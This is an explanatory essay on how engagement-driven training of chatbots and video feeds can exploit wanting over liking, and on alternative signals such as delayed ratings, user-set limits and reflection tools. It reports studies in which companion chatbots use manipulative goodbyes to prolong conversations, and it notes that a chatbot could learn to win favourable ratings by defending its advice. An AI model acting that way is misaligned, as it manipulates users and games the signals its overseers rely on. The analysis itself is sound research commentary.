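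Curiosity about an untold secret resembles wanting in that it pulls people toward a reward they haven't had yet. But a single hook may not involve any craving, and anger and politeness are not forms of wanting. The enjoyment questions were about whether it would be fun to continue, so they measured expected pleasure, and no one asked participants whether the secret was any good. Participants also hadn't chosen when to say goodbye, and some may have been in no hurry to leave. The experiments still establish that a chatbot can get many more messages out of people without increasing how much they expect to enjoy the conversation.

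### Attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this addiction. A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, looked at what earlier studies of robots and chatbots had measured. It found that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the evidence does not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

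The reviewers set strict standards for both attachment and addiction. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore, and suffers when they are apart. The British trial's main measure of attachment covers only the suffering when apart. Addiction requires losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of one's life, or continuing despite real harm. The trial didn't test for addiction, and five to ten minutes of paid conversation a day could hardly produce it.

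The review covers only 12 original studies, two of which had not been peer reviewed. The reviewers had lost the detailed records of their first search, and they don't claim their list is complete. With so little research, their conclusion means that addiction to chatbots is unproven, and it isn't evidence that nobody is addicted.

Other reviewers have had the same difficulty with definitions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, although many studies borrow the criteria for other behavioral addictions. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* counts at least four questionnaires on ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on substance use disorders, and warns against treating heavy or habitual use as a disorder. Such questionnaires can make an ordinary habit look like an illness, because someone who uses ChatGPT all day at work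 will say that it is constantly on their mind.

After the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users described grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal. They also resemble what people feel when a partner leaves, so distress alone can't show whether a user was addicted or attached. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes an analysis of online forums that found several kinds of chatbot addiction, each needing a different route to recovery. These accounts are a reason to take the problem seriously, but forum posts can't establish how common it is.

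### How training and wanting could feed each other

Even without addiction, a company could end up in a feedback loop. Suppose it keeps whichever version of its chatbot gets the most messages. If months of talking to that version make users want it more, they will send even more messages. The company will then take those messages as further proof that it chose the right version, and train the next one on them.

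An invented example shows how this could mislead a test. Suppose the number of messages someone sends each day depends on how much they enjoy the chatbot, how strong their wanting is and how warm the chatbot is:

Messages = enjoyment + wanting × warmth

A plain version has a warmth of 1 and a warm version has a warmth of 2.

| Who takes part in the test | Enjoyment (plain, warm) | Wanting | Messages to plain version | Messages to warm version |
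|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 10, 11 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Long-time users whose wanting hasn't grown | 10, 9 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 |
| Long-time users whose wanting has grown | 10, 9 | 2 | 12 | 13 |

With new users, the warm version wins, as it should, because people enjoy it more. After the novelty wears off, the plain version should win, and it does in the second row. But if using the warm version has increased wanting, the warm version wins again in the third row, even though people now enjoy it less than the plain one.

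The wanting has to attach to something specific about the warm version, because a stronger general urge to chat would add messages to both versions. If it added 2 to each figure in the second row, the plain version would get 12.5 messages and the warm one 12, so the plain version, which people enjoy more, would still win the test. Incentive salience attaches to particular cues, so people could plausibly come to want a certain tone or character.

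Parts of this loop are well documented. Chai Research and Meta have described selecting chatbots for continued conversation, and most of the new versions they tested increased it. The goodbye experiments also show that a chatbot can prolong a conversation without making it seem more enjoyable.

It is less clear whether selection for engagement produces such behavior. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' manipulative goodbyes come from training or from developers' instructions. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used them, even though its developers had published a method for training on engagement. A chatbot playing a jealous lover might also have learned its lines from fiction. Across the 100 models in the British study, relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Kirk and colleagues suspect that training on short-term preferences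 caused this increase, but the trend alone can't confirm it.

People's sadness and stated intentions partly support the claim that repeated use raises wanting. The situation in the third row had not arisen by the end of the trial, when people still found the warm versions 4 points more engaging. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but it might equally have leveled off.

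The last link is an inference, because none of these studies followed users whose wanting had grown to see whether they sent more messages, or whether a company then trained its next chatbot on the result. The closest evidence is a correlation among people who had been answering questions about the same chatbot for a month. Those who were sadder at parting from it were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship.

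People's dislike of excess could slow such a loop. The warmest chatbot in the British trial was less popular than the moderately warm one. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the goodbye messages to another 1,137 people, pleading and grabbing raised the stated intention to stop using the app from 46 points to 70 or more. A company that tracked cancellations as well as messages would have a reason to remove those replies. It would probably keep the replies that promised one more thing to say, since they had produced the most extra messages and left the intention to quit at 43.

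## Training signals that ask what users endorse

Besides counting messages and cancellations, companies can ask people what they thought of a video or a conversation, either right away or the next day, and train on the answers. They can also check who still uses the app months later, or let people decide in advance how they want to use it. The table shows how each option might apply to the person scrolling at midnight.

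| Signal | Example | When | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after use | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | During or just after a clip | Liking |
| "Worth your time" survey | "Was this video worth your time?" | Just after a clip | Endorsement, but of one clip |
| Delayed rating | "Are you glad you stayed up?" | The next morning | Endorsement |
| Long-term retention | The person still uses the app | Six months later | Whatever brings people back |
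| Limit or goal | "No more than half an hour after 11 p.m." | In advance | Endorsement |
| Reflection during use | "Do you want more videos like this?" | While scrolling | Considered desire |

The last column is an inference from what each question asks and when.

### Asking about a single video

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop for 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms represented were already using surveys about individual posts or videos, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive".

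One reason to ask users is that people engage with things they say they don't like. Cunningham and colleagues cite Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the company's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. That could be wanting without liking, though curiosity or anger would also explain it.

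The wording of a question strongly affects the answers. Workshop participants found that asking people whether a post made them angry often got different results from asking whether it would make others angry. They also considered "worth your time" a low bar, and found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which gave people more ways to say that a video was just fine.

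Asking people whether a video was worth their time comes closer to measuring endorsement than asking whether they were satisfied, because it encourages them to compare the video with other things they could have been doing. But their answers still apply to one video, not the whole session.

### How a model learns from so few answers

So few people answer these surveys that companies train a model to predict what everyone else would have said. Meta asks some viewers of Facebook Reels, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A small model learns to predict the answer from the main system's existing predictions about the viewer and the video. It needs relatively few answers because the main system has already learned a lot from viewers' behavior.

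Li and colleagues at Kuaishou worried that clicks and watch time would outweigh the survey answers, so they gave the answers a small, separate set of parameters inside the ranking model. Behavioral data can't change these parameters, but the main ranking uses them. The parameters are trained to rank videos that people called satisfying above ones they called unsatisfying, and a further training step moves the main ranking closer to that order.

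Bakhshi and colleagues, who asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, changed the ranking only when their model was fairly confident. If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, the video's score changes like this:

p above 0.76: add α

p below 0.38: subtract β × (0.38 − p)

p in between: no change

If α were 0.05 and β were 0.5 (invented values), a video with a p of 0.8 would gain 0.05, and one with a p of 0.18 would lose 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The researchers chose the thresholds so that about 80 percent of boosts and 60 percent of demotions would match what viewers said, which means about two in five demotions would be mistakes.

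Companies also correct for some groups of users answering surveys less often than others. Suppose an app has 1,000 casual users and 1,000 heavy users. Twenty casual users answer and 16 are satisfied, while only five heavy users answer and two are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 18 out of 25, or 72 percent. If each casual answer stands for 50 people and each heavy one for 200, the estimate falls to (16 × 50 + 2 × 200) ÷ 2,000 = 60 percent. The correction works only if the heavy users who answered resemble those who didn't. If the people most troubled by their use tend to skip the question, the estimate is still too high.

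The predictions are also rough. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, a video with a predicted score two standard deviations above average would be expected to get an actual rating only about 0.4 standard deviations above average.

Even rough predictions have improved feeds. In a seven-day test at Kuaishou, the new model increased satisfied answers by 0.5 to 0.9 percent and watch time by about half a percent. In Meta's test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent. In Bakhshi and colleagues' 14-day test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03 percent, but 2.6 percent fewer people marked videos as "not interested".

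These tests show that a platform can ask people what they think without losing engagement. They are weaker evidence about cravings, because a company has little reason to launch or publicize a change that increases satisfaction but reduces viewing. People also answered during or just after a video, when they might still have felt drawn to the next one.

### Asking again later

Little research has followed people's opinions of a recommender over time, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), which describes a news service that sends its readers a short survey every week.

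*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks chatbot users to rate an answer twice. The second request appears when the user opens a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, 44 hours apart on average.

Participants' trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 cases and fell in 20. Of the five changes the researchers tested, only the drop in trust was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.045). One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Most of the conversations were about homework. The study is too small to show how often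 people change their minds, but it shows that a second rating can reveal problems the first one missed.

A delayed rating of a chatbot's answer mostly reflects whether the answer turned out to be useful. A company that runs a feed could ask users in the morning whether they were glad they stayed up scrolling. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) treats regret as the loss people feel when their choice turns out worse than an alternative they gave up. On that view, the question should mention the sleep they gave up.

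One morning answer covers a whole session, so the system has to work out which clips caused any regret. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem and warn that training tends to drift toward whatever signal is plentiful. Identifying the types of content responsible is easier than identifying single clips. Suppose people regret 30 percent of sessions that include celebrity gossip and 20 percent of those that don't. A company would need answers about roughly 300 sessions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to choose at random which sessions include gossip, because people might watch more of it when they are already up late.

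A company could avoid some of the wait by asking people to predict their own reaction. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), members of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate films. When they rated the films at least 30 days later, the correlation between guess and rating was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a standard recommendation method and 0.44 for the site's own predictions. After six months or more, the correlations were 0.59, 0.37 and 0.33. But people were no better than the standard method at ranking films after 30 days, and seemed to do worse after 90 days, when only 27 people were left to compare.

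Those results suggest that people know something about their future liking that their past ratings don't reveal. But people choose films deliberately, and someone who can predict how much they will enjoy a film may be much worse at predicting how they will feel after watching an hour of clips.

### What platforms learned from retention

Platforms usually care more about whether people keep coming back over the long term than about any single click, but their tests are too short to measure this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 people from 15 platforms and four universities. Most industry tests last two weeks or less. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect halves every month, a one-week test would detect only about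 15 percent of the eventual effect (1 − 0.5^(7/30)).

Sometimes the long-term effect even goes the other way:

| Change | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from ranking | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
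| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort to find the same thing | Fewer return visits |

In the first case, filters against clickbait and ad-heavy pages made the biggest difference. Content that got attention and then disappointed people scored well on the short-term metrics but poorly on the long-term ones.

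Sigerson and colleagues think such reversals are rare and that published work overrepresents them because they make interesting stories. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months 95 percent of the time. Reversals are more common in a few areas, including content quality, so a company that relies on short tests is most likely to be wrong about content quality.

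Cunningham and colleagues also report that several platforms kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and that these users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. This would be a strong argument for engagement ranking if retention measured what is good for people.

Training on retention protects people against clickbait they soon tire of, but not against a craving that outlasts the pleasure. Smokers, for example, keep coming back to cigarettes, and a retention measure would count their lasting craving as a benefit, as would methods based on the timing of return visits.

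### Limits and goals that users set

A viewing limit that someone sets in the afternoon is better evidence of what they endorse, since they have thought about their use and aren't looking at the next clip. The limit indicates how much they want to watch but not which videos to show, so a ranking system can't use it directly.

One solution would be to count only the time people spend within their own limits. Suppose a prank clip leads to 10 more minutes of viewing on average, 8 of them past the viewer's limit, and a cooking clip leads to 6 more minutes, 1 of them past the limit. A system trained on total time would favor the prank clip, 10 minutes to 6, but one trained on time within the limit would favor the cooking clip, 5 minutes to 2.

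People can also describe what they want. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that builds a social media feed from goals that users state in their own words. But general goals may leave out what matters in a particular case. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in chatbot answers with the answers they rated highly. Length had the strongest influence on ratings, but the survey hadn't asked about it. People's stated priorities did not detectably help predict how much they rewarded length, while their requests for shorter or longer answers in other conversations did help predict it. A company that wants to know what people endorse should ask about actual examples as well as general goals.

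The larger obstacle is that hardly anyone changes their settings. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that at most a few percent of users used any ranking controls other than choosing whom to follow. Prompts and more visible buttons can help, and one platform increased participation as much as tenfold.

### Compass

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts meant to get people to reflect without leaving the feed. Users say what they want to see more of or avoid. If someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, the extension might suggest avoiding video games. When it is unclear whether a clip matches a preference, the extension prompts the user to clarify.

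Compass then influences YouTube's recommender from the outside. If fewer than 6 percent of the videos in the past 48 hours match something the person asked for, it searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube records this as ordinary engagement and adjusts its recommendations. Compass can also insert videos into the feed and remove ones the person wants to avoid.

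The researchers tested Compass for ten days on 15 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, whom they recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or adjust the feed again. Each person used their version for up to five half-hour sessions.

| | Compass | Comparison version |
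|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed that people had asked for | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of simulated viewing, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds, and the two groups found their versions about equally easy to use. One person in the comparison group forgot the system was there.

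Compass was designed to add content that users asked for, so the increase in that content isn't surprising. But users also spent about a fifth more of their time on the videos they had asked for than those videos' share of the feed would predict, so they apparently didn't request videos they thought they should watch and then skip them. However, many of the requests were for things like a favorite sitcom or restaurants in New York, which they probably enjoyed anyway.

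Compass users rated their time as better spent than the others did, but the difference wasn't significant. The groups also didn't differ in how much unwanted content they saw, perhaps because both versions filtered it out. The researchers note that people mostly named topics and rarely mentioned compulsive use, even though a page in Compass summarized their viewing habits. The study shows that small prompts can get people to keep refining a feed for ten days, but not that they reduce disowned cravings. It was also too small to give precise estimates.

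A larger test would need a platform's cooperation. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes researchers working with Meta employees to make volunteers' Facebook feeds respond to their feedback over several months.

### When the answers mislead

People may give answers that make them look good or that they think they should give. Someone who loved a prank video may say it wasn't worth their time because they're embarrassed to have watched it. Survey designers sometimes get around this by asking what other people would think, but that replaces the person's own view with a guess about everyone else's. Asking later doesn't necessarily help, since people may be more ashamed the next day.

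Asking can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. One participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily chatbots affirm people, so the study may have caused some of the loss of trust it measured. Changing people's minds this way isn't necessarily bad, because reflection is supposed to do that, but a company that writes the questions can push people in the direction it prefers.

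A signal also becomes less reliable once a system trains on it. Video makers could learn to end by telling viewers that the last minute was worthwhile, and a chatbot could learn to defend its advice so well that users rate it highly the next day. Users also exploit signals. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which people on Twitter reported posts to benefit themselves or a cause.

One response is to combine signals that fail in different ways. For example, a clip might do well on watch time and immediate satisfaction but keep appearing in sessions people regret. Facebook engineers took a model that predicts what people will dislike and added data on clicks on the small X that hides a post. This raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 percent and cut widely shared inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. Platforms can also survey users at random so that a small group of enthusiasts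 can't dominate the results. They can keep one question out of training to check whether the others still work.

Combining signals works less well when they share a cause of error. If a chatbot persuades someone of something false, they may approve of the conversation immediately, the next day and a month later. Asking again later helps only if they have discovered the mistake by then.

### Who decides what is good for the user

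When someone watches until two in the morning and says at breakfast that they regret it, a company has to choose whether to train on the viewing or the regret. Anderson and colleagues would give long-term benefit more weight. They argue that every provider of large language models should offer a mode trained for users' well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would choose whether to turn it on, and whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them like a coach. The chatbot would have to explain its objections, and users could overrule it.

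Well-being is very hard to train on directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically move broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A test would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Anderson and colleagues suggest using more immediate outcomes, such as progress toward a goal the user has chosen, or less regret.

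In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem starts with treating all preferences alike. Some economists propose excluding choices influenced by addiction, but Edelman and colleagues reply that an outsider then has to judge which choices those are.

Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative, "thick models of value", which would also represent why something matters to a person. For example, an assistant might learn that someone who asks about their health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. They say these models wouldn't impose a single idea of a good life, but admit that the models are still mostly theoretical.

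Critics of paternalism would reply that someone still has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate things most people would recognize as values, such as love and responsibility, from addictions and passing tastes. Someone who likes spending every evening on silly videos, and has thought about it, could still have that preference classed as an addiction or a passing taste. So could the users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. A company's disapproval can come from bad reasons, as Huck Finn's did.

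Surveys don't remove this worry, because companies choose the questions. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The company may have been right to demote those posts, but if the claim is true, the survey mainly helped the company justify a decision it already wanted to make.

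Leaving people's choices alone isn't neutral either. An internal Meta document reported that 0.72 percent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure measures what people really prefer, and Meta had to pick a default. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems people use every day inevitably shape what they want, so the question is which kinds of influence are acceptable. They point out that public health programs already try to change people's desire to smoke.

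There is good reason to doubt that engagement training simply respects people's choices, but that doesn't entitle a company to train users toward its own idea of a good life. The case for intervening is strongest when people have asked for it. If someone sets an 11:30 p.m. limit in the afternoon and chooses to make any change wait until the next day, an app that stops at 11:30 is following their instructions, even if they are annoyed at midnight. Hiding silly videos from people who have never complained about them is much harder to justify. The drawback of waiting to be asked is that few people change their settings, and those with the strongest cravings may never set a limit.
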